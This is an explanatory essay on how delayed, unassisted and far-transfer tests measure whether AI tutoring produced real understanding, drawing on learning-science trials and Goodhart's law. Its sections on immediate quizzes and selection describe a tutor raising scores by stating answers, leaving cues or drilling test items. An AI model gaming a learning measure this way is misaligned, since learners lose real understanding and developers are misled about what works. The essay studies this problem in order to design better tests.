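# Delayed, unassisted and far-transfer tests of human understanding: how they work and how far they resist gaming

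## What is being measured, and how a measure gets gamed

Delayed, unassisted and far-transfer tests measure what a person understands after a lesson by letting time pass, taking away help and setting problems unlike the ones in the lesson. They are relevant to AI because they can be used to check whether a language model's explanation or tutoring worked.

A school choosing between two tutoring systems wants to know which one leaves its pupils with a better understanding. A developer comparing two versions of one system wants to know the same, and may also train the system by rewarding it when learners score well, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. Both have to infer understanding from learners' answers, explanations and choices, because they cannot observe it directly. That inference can be wrong even when nobody is trying to raise the score, and it becomes less reliable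 when a system is trained to raise it.

### What counts as understanding

A workable definition is that a person understands a subject to the extent that they can explain it, answer "what if this were different?" questions about it, and solve problems in it that they have not seen before.

The "what if" part comes from the philosophy of science. Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under other conditions. Hitchcock and Woodward add that answering "what if" questions tells us what the outcome depends on. Some philosophers also support the part about new problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Elgin, de Regt and Wilkenfeld hold that people who grasp how things connect can do things that others cannot, such as draw new inferences. A mechanic who understands engines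 can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest.

Philosophers dispute whether understanding consists only of abilities. Sullivan and Khalifa accept that it involves abilities but deny that these are special, since even knowing that a traffic light is red takes an ability to track its colour. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, ties the grasp of an explanation to one particular ability, that of recognising instances of the properties it mentions. Others think it also matters how a person came by their grasp, so two people with identical abilities might differ in what they understand. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who understands something must be able to put it into words, which is a reason not to rest a test on explanation alone. Testing does not require settling most of these disputes, because someone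 who fails all three tasks very probably does not understand, and success at all three is about as much evidence of understanding as behaviour can provide.

Asking learners whether they understood is no substitute for testing them. De Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. A fluent AI explanation could give learners a strong feeling that they understand, whether or not they do.

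### Two tutors and a medical test

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100. A test detects it in 90% of people who have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of people who do not. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

The answer is about 15%. Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, cite a meta-analysis in which only about 5% of people without instruction solved such problems when the numbers were percentages. A common mistake is to give the detection rate, here 90%, which ignores how rare the disease is.

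Now take two AI tutors. Tutor A teaches Bayes's theorem as a formula with three slots:

P(ill, given a positive test) = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The learner puts in the numbers, gets 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, and writes 15%. A then sets more questions with the same wording but new percentages until the learner makes no mistakes.

Tutor B has the learner imagine 10,000 people. Of these, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, but 5% of them, 495 people, test positive too. So only 90 of the 585 people who test positive are ill. B then spends time on why that share is so low (there are so many healthy people that even a small error rate among them produces more false positives than true ones) and on what would happen if the disease affected 1 person in 10. In that case there would be 900 true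 positives and 450 false ones, so the same positive result would mean a two-in-three chance of illness.

B's additions closely match the working definition. Steib and colleagues make a similar distinction within their own subject. Beyond calculation, they name "covariation", which is judging what follows when an input changes, and "communication", which is explaining the result. Their trial was careful and its course materials covered both, but their paper reports scores only for calculation, the part that a formula handles best.

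### The immediate quiz

An immediate quiz is a test, given during or just after a lesson, on problems like those practised. Both groups take one at the end of the lesson, with ten questions that each give three percentages and a blank. Suppose A's learners average 9 out of 10 and B's average 7, which makes A the better tutor by this measure. B spent part of the lesson on the reasons, and its learners make more mistakes converting percentages into numbers of people.

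Psychologists have long distrusted this kind of evidence. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) distinguish performance, what a person can do during a lesson or right after it, from learning, the lasting change that supports later retention and transfer, and call performance an often unreliable index of learning. Quiz scores can therefore mislead even when nobody has tuned the tutor to the quiz. When somebody has, the tutor can also use shortcuts, which are teaching moves that raise the score more than they raise understanding, and three of these require no ingenuity.

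The crudest way to game the quiz is to state the answer. If the quiz contains the case from the lesson, a learner who has read "about 15%" can write "about 15%". A tutor can also give the learner a reason to repeat. The philosopher Alison Hills points out that a person can accept a "because" claim on someone's word with only a dim sense of how its two halves connect. Telling can sometimes pass on understanding, though. If a colleague asks why you are late, answering "traffic" seems to be enough, since the colleague already knows how traffic works. A learner who has just met false alarms for the first time has no such background, and a correct quiz answer doesn't show whether they understood the reason or only repeated it.

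A tutor can also leave cues in view, such as a formula at the top of the screen, a worked example one scroll up, or a diagram with the numbers already filled in. Research on medical tests gives some idea of how much such cues can raise scores. In the meta-analysis that Steib and colleagues cite, wording the question in counts of people instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to about 25%, without any instruction. They also cite work in which people given a good diagram got about 60% right. Such aids are useful in a clinic, but in a quiz they raise the score whether or not the person could manage without them.

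Another way to game a quiz is to drill its own items, as Tutor A does. Familiarity alone has some effect. In the trial by Steib and colleagues, the control group took no course, but its modelled share of correct answers rose by about 11 percentage points between two tests on the same day, presumably because the students had now seen that sort of question. The researchers used two of the same items in both tests so that they could compare scores over time. Repeating items does little harm when nobody adjusts the course to raise the score, but a tutor rewarded for the score could put those items into the lesson.

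### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general principle behind this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Understanding teaching is more useful than measuring it* (2015) applies that version to universities that test students on entry and at graduation to see how much they have gained.

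Gaming a measure means raising the score without improving what it stands for, or while making that worse. The term doesn't imply bad intent or, in the case of an AI system, any intent at all. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) describes how the auditing of British universities had become an end in itself, to the detriment of the work being audited. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) lists "optimising teaching indicators" among the ways academics and managers respond to performance pressure, and describes some of these responses as defensive behaviour by people trying to survive in a demanding system.

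"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and they call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

The regressional variant is purely statistical and arises when the measure is the goal plus noise, M = G + noise. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a tutor on twenty classes and keeps the version with the best quiz average. That version probably both teaches well and had a quick class or some lucky guesses. If teaching quality and luck vary equally across the versions, and both follow a bell curve, a winner that scored 10 points above average is, on the best estimate, only 5 points better. Picking it is still better than picking at random, but it is a mistake to credit all 10 points to the teaching. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure. Larger classes reduce the error,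 but no choice of questions removes it.

Extremal Goodhart concerns scores outside the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Higher quiz scores may go with better understanding across ordinary lessons, where classes average between 40% and 80%. A tutor that brings every class to 98% has left that range, and the relationship may not hold there. One example in the paper is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can bear. A quiz has a similar defect at the top of its scale, where a learner who has mastered one question type and a learner who could teach the subject can both score 10 out of 10.

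The causal variant fits Tutor A best. Learners who understand the medical test work out a procedure on their own, and the procedure gives them the right answers. Tutor A teaches the procedure directly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an intervention on an intermediary between the goal (understanding) and the metric (the score). In their simple model, the intervention makes the two independent, so the score rises but no longer carries any information about understanding. A's developer may have made this mistake honestly, correctly noticing that learners who understood the topic could all use the formula and concluding that teaching the formula would produce understanding. In the paper's school example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skill will probably weaken the correlation between scores on two tests.

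The adversarial variant requires a second party whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. According to the paper, such schemes exploit a cause of the score that the authority ignored because it had never varied. In tutoring, prior exposure to the quiz's items could be that cause. As long as no lesson included the items, exposure was the same for every student and explained none of the differences in their scores. If a tutor is rewarded for quiz scores, however, training will favour any behaviour that increases exposure. This mechanism is the same whether or not a trained tutor counts as an "adversary".

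Manheim and Garrabrant also note that how much these effects matter depends on how much optimising power is aimed at the measure. Training a tutor on a quiz score over many thousands of lessons applies far more of it than reading the score once to compare two finished tutors, so a quiz that served well enough for the comparison may fail badly as a reward.

### The claim to be tested

The causal and adversarial variants call for a test on which shortcuts help less, since larger classes and a higher ceiling do little about either. The thesis is that removing the tutor, delaying the test and asking unfamiliar questions each make Tutor A's advantage harder to keep. Removing the tutor also removes the formula in its box. After some weeks, a learner who has forgotten one term of the formula has little to rebuild it from, whereas a learner who can picture 10,000 people can start again from the picture.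 A question about cameras that pick out banned fans at a football ground, or about what happens when the disease becomes more common, does not look like anything A drilled. How far the three conditions reinforce one another is a separate question. A stricter test is still a measure that a tutor could learn to game, but doing so should be harder.

There is some direct evidence on this topic, and it is mixed. In Ruscio's *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning* (2003), 113 students learned to solve a mammogram problem with either the formula or one of three layouts based on counts. The groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson. Four weeks later, the formula group solved fewer problems than every other group and showed a poorer understanding of the reasoning. The delayed test therefore revealed a difference that did not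 show up on the immediate one. However, each of the four groups had fewer than thirty students, and the formula group started level with the others, whereas A's learners start ahead in the example.

The trial by Steib and colleagues was much larger, with 515 students of law and medicine and a second test about eight weeks after the course, and its results are less favorable to Tutor B. Students who learned with counts alone did not improve significantly more than students who learned with an ordinary school probability tree, either on the day or eight weeks later. Students whose course combined counts with a diagram called a double tree clearly did best. For a student of average mathematical attainment, the model's estimates are about 56% correct on the day and 34% at follow-up with counts alone, against 72% and 57% with the double tree. Delay widened the gap between those two courses from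 16 points to 23, but the double tree was already ahead on the day, so an immediate quiz would have ranked them in the same order.

Counts of people therefore don't guarantee understanding, so the greater understanding of B's learners has to be an assumption of the example. A's early lead is also an assumption, chosen because an immediate quiz misleads most in that case. The thesis could still turn out false. If A's learners kept their two-point lead a month later, without the tutor, on both the football-ground problem and the question about a more common disease, it would be reasonable to conclude that the drilling had taught them something after all.

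## Practice that lowers scores now and raises them later

Psychologists call Tutor A's kind of drilling blocked practice, and it usually produces fast improvement. But they have found that students often score higher on tests days or weeks later when they learn with methods that cause more mistakes during the lesson than when they use blocked practice or other methods that feel efficient, such as rereading. If the same holds for AI tutoring, the tutor whose students do best on an immediate quiz will sometimes not be the one whose students do best on a delayed test.

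### Storage strength and retrieval strength

People can keep learning after their performance stops improving. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment in which Krueger had two groups study word lists until they could recall every word. One group stopped there, while the other kept going until it had done twice as much study. Both groups would have scored full marks on a quiz at that point, but the group that studied longer recalled more on tests up to 28 days later. So some of Tutor A's repetition may do lasting good even after its learners' scores stop rising. Scores can also rise during a lesson with little of the gain lasting, which is a bigger problem for anyone who compares tutors by an immediate quiz.

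In 1992 Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed an explanation that covers both cases, which Bjork summarises in *Structuring the Conditions of Training to Achieve Elite Performance*. Storage strength is how well something is embedded in memory, including how closely it connects with other things the person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now, which depends on how recently the person used it and on cues in the situation. A hotel guest can give her room number instantly because its retrieval strength is high, but she will probably have forgotten it a month later because its storage strength is low. On this account, performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength, but storage strength slows the loss of retrieval strength and makes it quicker to rebuild.

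The Bjorks also assume that the easier something is to retrieve, the less practice adds to its storage strength. A learner who has just used the three-slot formula still has it in mind, so using it again immediately adds little. Using it three days later, when she has to reconstruct it, adds more. Some forgetting between sessions is therefore useful, as long as she can still recall the formula. If she can't, the attempt probably doesn't help her unless somebody shows her the answer.

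Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that lower performance now but improve retention or transfer later. His examples include spacing out study sessions, mixing topics, varying the task, giving less feedback, and using tests in place of presentations. Varied practice can prepare people for a test better than drilling the exact test item, at least in beanbag throwing. In a 1978 study by Kerr and Booth, which Soderstrom and Bjork describe, some children practised throwing beanbags at a target from three feet away, and others practised from two and four feet. On a later test from three feet, the children who had never practised at that distance were more accurate than those who had.

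### Retrieval practice

Trying to recall something is a way to learn it, as well as a way to check whether one has learned it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared recall with rereading. In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates studied two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student read one passage for two seven-minute periods. They read the other for seven minutes, then spent seven minutes writing down as much as they could remember, with no feedback. A third of the students took a final recall test after five minutes, a third after two days, and a third after a week.

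After five minutes, students recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had tested themselves on. After two days, they recalled less of the reread passage (54%) than of the self-tested one (68%), and the same was true after a week (42% and 56%).

The second experiment had 180 students and a single passage. Roediger and Karpicke divided the learning session into four periods and varied how many of them went on reading and how many on recall:

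| Learning session | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 71% | 61% |

The order after a week is the reverse of the order after five minutes, although the gap between 56% and 61% is small enough to be chance. The reversal between the top and bottom rows is large. Measured by effect size (d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of scores), rereading was ahead by 1.22 after five minutes, and repeated recall was ahead by 1.26 after a week. The students who only read went through the passage about 14 times, compared with about three times for those who spent most of the session on recall.

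The self-testers spent longer on the task in the second experiment, where recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods only five. But the periods were equal in the first experiment, and the ranking reversed there too. The self-testers had also practised the same task as the final test, which Roediger and Karpicke offer as part of the explanation. This can't fully explain the result, because the self-testers had the same advantage on the test given after five minutes and still did worse. A more important limit is that the score counts ideas recalled from a passage, so a student could write down most of the passage about the sun and still be unable to answer a single "what if" question about it.

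### Spacing

Spacing means spreading a fixed amount of study over several sessions. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1981 experiment by Bloom and Shuell in which high school students studied French vocabulary for either 30 minutes on one day or 10 minutes on each of three consecutive days. The two groups had almost identical scores on a test taken right after their last session, but seven days later the students who had spaced their study recalled more words.

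Other spacing experiments did produce a reversal. Balota and colleagues (1989) had younger and older adults learn unrelated word pairs such as "kitten" and "dime", with the repetitions of each pair either bunched together or spread out. Both age groups did better on the bunched pairs when the test on a pair came two items after its last appearance, but better on the spread-out pairs when 20 other items came in between.

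Spacing out practice can help with problem-solving as well as vocabulary. The blog Psychology in Action recounts a 2006 study in which Rohrer and Taylor taught people to count the possible orderings of a set of items when some of the items are identical. Half did ten practice problems in one session, and half did five in each of two sessions. One week after practice, the two groups did not differ significantly, but after four weeks the group that had spread out its practice did much better. Even a test given a week after practice can therefore be too early to show which schedule is better.

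The effect has also appeared in an ordinary university course. *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer and Hartwig, 2023) describes a pre-calculus course in which Lyle and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned students to one of two practice schedules. Both groups worked the same problems, but one group spread the problems on each topic over three weekly sessions. That group scored significantly higher on the final exam and on a follow-up exam four weeks later. The other group's practice was already slightly spaced, because its students met each topic in lectures, assignments and exams, so the advantage came from additional spacing.

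### Interleaving

Rohrer and Hartwig use a word problem to explain that blocked practice leaves out choosing a method. A bug crawls 24 cm east and then 7 cm north, and the student has to find how far it is from where it started. The answer is 25 cm, by Pythagoras's theorem, but the question doesn't mention a triangle. Halfway down a page of Pythagoras problems, a student can apply the theorem without asking whether it fits. If the previous problem was about percentages, she has to work out which method to use. Interleaving mixes problem types so that students practise this choice.

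Interleaving also spaces the problems of each type, so it was unclear whether the mixing itself added anything. Taylor and Rohrer (2010), in *The Effect of Interleaving Practice*, kept the spacing fixed while children practised four kinds of mathematics problem in mixed or blocked order. Mixing lowered scores during practice but doubled scores on a test one day later. The children's errors suggested that mixed practice had made them better at matching each problem to the right procedure. Chen (2021) also argues that spacing and interleaving have distinct causes.

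Rohrer and colleagues then ran a classroom trial with 787 seventh-grade students in 54 classes at five Florida schools. The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the US Department of Education, funded the trial and summarises it in *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2016). The researchers randomly assigned each class to mostly mixed or mostly blocked practice of the same problems. Students did the assignments over about four months and then completed a review assignment. A month later, they took an unannounced test. The mixed classes averaged 61% and the blocked classes 38%, an effect size of 0.83.

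The trial's design was strong. In its official review, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2020), What Works Clearinghouse found that the trial meets its standards "without reservations". But the trial's main result comes from a single late test, so the evidence that interleaving first lowers scores and then raises them must come from smaller experiments like Taylor and Rohrer's.

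Matlen, in *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, reports preliminary results from a replication across eight US school districts, with 813 students in 51 classes so far. Four weeks after the last assignment, the students who had mixed practice were ahead by an effect size of only 0.18, just short of statistical significance, compared with 0.83 in the Florida trial. Andy Matuschak's notes on the Florida trial quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.97. A rough calculation from Matlen's statistics gives an interval from about zero to a little under 0.4, so the two don't overlap. The replication ran for a full school year instead of half, used an online platform and covered many more schools, so it is hard to say why the effect was so much smaller. A third group of students has yet to be added, but for now 0.83 looks like a poor guide to what a typical school should expect.

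The kind of test matters too. *The Myth that Blocking One's Study or Practice by Topic or Skill* (Bjork and Bjork, 2019) describes a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people learned three sequences of arm movements. Those who practised one sequence at a time were faster throughout practice. Ten days later, they did far worse than the mixed-practice group on a test that mixed the sequences, but only very slightly worse on a test that took one sequence at a time. A delayed quiz of ten medical-test questions in a row could therefore miss most of what interleaving teaches, because the people taking it never have to decide what kind of problem they are facing.

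### Learners often prefer the worse method

At the end of the learning session in their second experiment, Roediger and Karpicke asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week. Students who had only read the passage gave an average rating of 4.8, compared with 4.0 for those who had spent three periods recalling it. A week later, the students who had only read it remembered the least.

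People can make this mistake even after taking the test. In a 2008 study by Kornell and Bjork, participants learned to recognise the styles of 12 artists from six landscapes by each. They saw some artists' paintings in a row, or "blocked", and other artists' paintings mixed together. On the test, 78% of participants were better at identifying new paintings by the artists they had seen in mixed order. The researchers had expected blocking to work better, since it makes an artist's habits easier to notice. When asked afterwards which order had helped more, 78% of participants said that blocking had been at least as good.

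Bjork and Bjork also describe attempts to correct this belief. Yan and colleagues (2016) told participants that 90% of people do better with the mixed order, but 60% still said that blocking had been as good or better for them. In another condition, the researchers showed participants their own scores and asked them to explain the difference. Of the 45 who had done better on the mixed artists, 58% said those artists happened to be easier, but of the 20 who had done better on the blocked artists, 80% credited the schedule.

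Bjork and Bjork suggest that people believe blocked practice works better because seeing one artist's work in a row gives a feeling of fluency, and because most people have been taught in blocks all their lives. The belief also affects how people plan their own study. Rohrer and Hartwig cite a study in which college students designed what they thought would be the most effective schedule of mathematics practice and mostly chose blocks.

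Mixed practice seems to make learners better at judging how well they have learned. In an experiment by Simon and Bjork (2002), people learned three keystroke patterns, each with its own target time, and predicted how close they would come to those times the next day. Those who had practised in blocks were grossly overconfident, while those who had practised in mixed order made much more accurate predictions, presumably because their practice better reflected how hard the task was.

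A satisfaction rating at the end of a lesson can mislead in the same way. Learners who rate a tutor by how much they seem to have learned are mostly reporting how easily the material comes to mind at that moment. A rating added to an immediate quiz may therefore look like an independent check but repeat the quiz's error.

### Selecting an AI on early results

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a tutor, one that has learners reread and one that has them recall, and gets the same results as Roediger and Karpicke's two extreme groups. Learners who reread score 83% on the immediate quiz, compared with 71% for those who recall, and they are also more confident (4.8 versus 4.0), so the developer keeps the rereading version. A week later, its learners remember only 40%, compared with 61% for the recall version, and running the same immediate quiz with ten times as many learners would only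 have made the developer more certain of the wrong choice.

Bjork described this problem among military instructors. They rarely find out how their trainees perform after deployment, and their superiors are likely to judge them by how trainees do during the course. Instructors can therefore drift towards methods that make trainees improve quickly, and away from the difficulties that would help them later. Training an AI tutor on immediate scores or ratings would apply the same pressure more systematically. It would probably produce a tutor that rarely asks learners to recall anything unaided and groups similar problems together.

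This is an inference from experiments on people, and it is stronger for some methods than for others. Self-testing and mixing can lower early scores, so selection on those scores would discourage them. Spacing sometimes leaves early scores unchanged, as in the French vocabulary experiment, and selection would then neither favor nor discourage it. But a developer who evaluates a tutor within a single session can't reward it for spacing lessons over several days, because the evaluation ends before the next lesson begins.

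### Difficulties that do not help

A tutor won't necessarily improve learning by making its lessons harder. Bjork stresses that many difficulties are undesirable both during learning and afterwards, and that even a desirable one becomes undesirable if learners can't overcome it. Asking learners to produce an answer can help those who know enough to have a chance of succeeding, but a learner who has never learned about false alarms may just get stuck if her tutor asks her to derive Bayes's theorem. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, students recalled about 70% of the passage on their first attempt after one reading period. The researchers suspected that self-testing works best soon after study, when the success rate is high.

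Mixing can also hinder learning when the hard part is seeing what several examples have in common. Kornell and Bjork showed this with puzzles in which participants had to find the one word that fits before several others, such as "fire" for "cracker", "wood" and "truck". Spreading each puzzle's clues among those for other puzzles made the answers extremely hard to find, and participants later remembered more solutions when the clues had come together. Experiments by Carvalho and Goldstone, which Bjork and Bjork also describe, support a more general rule: blocking tends to help when learners struggle to find the features that define a category, and mixing tends to help when they struggle to tell categories apart.

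A sensible compromise is to start with blocked practice and then mix. When Yan and colleagues (2017) tried this with the paintings, it worked about as well as mixing from the start and better than blocking throughout. Rohrer and Hartwig also recommend some blocked practice for new material and suggest that weaker students may need more of it. They want students to see the solution to every problem soon after attempting it, because students fail more often in mixed practice and learn little from a failure without feedback.

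The right amount of difficulty therefore depends on the learner, the material and the stage of the lesson. An AI tutor that sees every answer could in principle adjust the difficulty for each person, but early scores are a poor guide. A useful difficulty and a bad explanation can lower today's score in much the same way, and it takes a later test to tell them apart.

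## Taking the AI away

When a learner answers questions with an AI tutor still open, the score measures what the two can do together. Someone who copies the right answer gets the same mark as someone who works it out. In an unassisted test, people work without the AI under study or any equivalent AI help, so the score depends on what they can do themselves.

Assisted and unassisted scores can differ a great deal. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had 111 people finish a game of Othello with advice from a chatbot, and then finish two similar games alone. The researchers gave the chatbot the best move for every position. One player asked "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times. That player narrowly won the assisted game, with 33 of the 64 discs, but averaged only 24 in the two unassisted games. Another player never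 asked for a move but asked about principles, such as whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones. This player lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, but averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

These two are extreme cases of a general pattern. Among the 97 players who finished every game, those who did better with the chatbot tended to do worse without it (a rank correlation of −0.31, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed). Assisted scores can therefore be a poor predictor of who will do well alone. Because all the players used the same chatbot, we can't tell from this correlation which of two chatbots teaches better.

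Removing Tutor A doesn't undo the effects of its drilling. A learner who has just filled in the three slots twenty times can probably write them out from memory, so Tutor A may keep much of its lead if the unassisted test comes right after the lesson.

### What people may still use

Banning AI does not determine whether people can use a textbook, a calculator or a search engine. The access rule defines which resources they may use, and changing it changes the ability the test measures.

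In a closed-book test on the medical-test problem, a learner has to remember a method and carry it out. If she can use her own notes, she has less to remember, but she still has to find the right page and see how it applies. Tutor A's learners will probably have copied down the formula, so allowing notes restores much of the help they lost when the AI was removed. With ordinary web search, anyone can find Bayes's theorem in seconds, so the score mostly reflects whether they recognise the kind of problem, know what to search for and can judge what they find. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the results, so a test that allows search has to block those answers to remain unassisted.

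The same tool can be harmless in one test and ruin another. A calculator will do the division in the medical-test problem, but the learner still has to decide what to divide by what. In a test of adding fractions, a calculator could do everything the test is meant to measure. A reasonable policy is to allow tools only for the parts of a task the test isn't meant to measure.

An access rule also needs enforcing. In a laboratory experiment in Berlin, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, 2025) blocked all other websites and had staff check that students had closed the AI tutor before the test. Two of the 336 students still kept the tutor or the textbook open in the background.

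The problem may be much larger without supervision. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied placement tests on ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs four of the researchers. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter into one. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests but rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. Judging by the unsupervised scores alone, students seemed to be getting better at word problems.

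The most likely explanation is that many unsupervised students were using AI during the test. But the researchers couldn't observe AI use directly, and the 25% fall is an imprecise estimate, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. FutureEd also points out that the paper, released in June 2026, had not yet been peer reviewed. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, an evaluation of AI assistants' performance on university courses, recommends designing unsupervised assessments on the assumption that students will use AI.

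### Trials in which AI help lowered unassisted scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes the best-known trial, which took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand students each received one of three kinds of practice. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

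Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third set had "GPT Tutor", whose instructions contained the correct solutions and common student mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports these results:

| | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
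|---|---|---|
| Control (average score out of 100) | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | +14 points (48% higher) | −5 points (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | +36 points (127% higher) | −0.4 points (no detectable difference) |

GPT Tutor's result may be the more instructive of the two. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did no better than the control group on an exam minutes later. The standard error suggests a true effect between 3 points worse and 2 points better. A developer looking only at practice scores would have judged both tutors very successful.

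Bastani and colleagues concluded that the harm came mainly from students using GPT Base as a "crutch". Its mistakes were another possible cause, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" But students did not do clearly worse on the exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong.

More accurate AI doesn't seem to solve this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. Participants solved 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading-comprehension problems. The AI groups had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution to each problem. After only about ten minutes of use, they lost access to it, and everyone attempted three more problems.

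| Experiment | People analysed | Correct on the final problems (AI group vs control) | Skipped (AI group vs control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% vs 73% | 20% vs 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% vs 77% | 10% vs 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% vs 89% | 8% vs 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but a weak participant with the assistant could pass that check by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the effect size fell from 0.42 to 0.19.

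Giving up could account for up to half of the gap, since in each experiment the extra skipping was about half as large as the drop in correct answers. In the second experiment, though, the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and could skip without penalty, so students with a grade at stake might have tried harder. One of the three final fraction problems was an exact repeat of a practice problem, so the test partly measured whether people had paid attention the first time.

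*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a larger effect among programmers, though in a much smaller trial. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew, and then took a quiz. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who coded by hand averaged 67%. Anthropic gives an effect size of 0.74 and says the biggest gap was on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to The Decoder, the engineers without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio, which apparently helped them understand how it worked.

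AI help doesn't always lower later scores, even when people can get answers on request. Li and colleagues also had a comparison group of 100 people play all three Othello games without a chatbot. In the first game, people using the chatbot finished with about six more discs than the comparison group. In the games without it, the two groups were almost level, so having used the chatbot did no measurable harm on average.

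### Trials in which AI help raised them

Fischer and colleagues got a more positive result. They had 334 university students study seven pages of an economics textbook for 25 minutes, then take a multiple-choice test without the text or notes. Students earned €0.25 per correct answer. One group had only the textbook, a second also had a GPT-4-based tutor for all 25 minutes, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone.

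Students with either kind of access scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. The researchers had predicted that making students read first would work best, but it was unrestricted access that produced the clear gain, of 0.34 standard deviations. The group that had to wait did not do significantly better than the control group. (The difference between the two AI groups fell just short of statistical significance, so it may not be real.)

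The two trials therefore suggest that AI does harm when it does the work that practice is supposed to make the learner do. The simpler lesson that AI should hold back doesn't fit all the evidence. In the Turkish trial, that work was solving problems, and GPT Base could do it for the students. In Berlin, students had a text to understand and no exercises, so they could ask for an explanation of a difficult passage but had no answer to copy. This explanation is an inference from comparing two trials that also differed in subject, age and incentives, and neither trial tested it directly.

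Unassisted performance also varied with how people had used the AI. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Othello players who asked the chatbot for moves tended to play better during the assisted game and worse afterwards. Players who used at least 40% of their messages to explain their own thinking later outscored people who had never had the chatbot, by nearly two discs a game.

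Neither study assigned people to a way of using the AI, so people who like to think things through may both ask for hints and do better alone. Li and colleagues found that the link with thinking aloud remained after they adjusted for players' skill before getting help. But they warn that their measures of skill barely predicted how well people played alone, which makes the adjustment weak evidence.

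A designer can at least make the useful behaviour more likely. GPT Tutor did so by withholding answers, and its students avoided the harm that GPT Base caused. But GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice, so the trial can't isolate the effect of withholding answers. Such a tutor's apparent benefit also depends on what the control group does. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, reports a 17% learning gain from AI-written help in mathematics and 1.85% for people who had no help. GPT Tutor's students were compared with students who had just heard the same lesson and had their textbooks and notes open.

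### Learning less is different from losing ability

Liu and colleagues' experiments don't establish the "measurable erosion" of people's abilities that they describe. The control group spent the session practising fractions, so the AI group may have ended up behind because it had practised less, without losing any ability. People who used the AI for answers scored 10 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the pretest, but the pretest had only one-step problems, and two of the three final problems took more steps.

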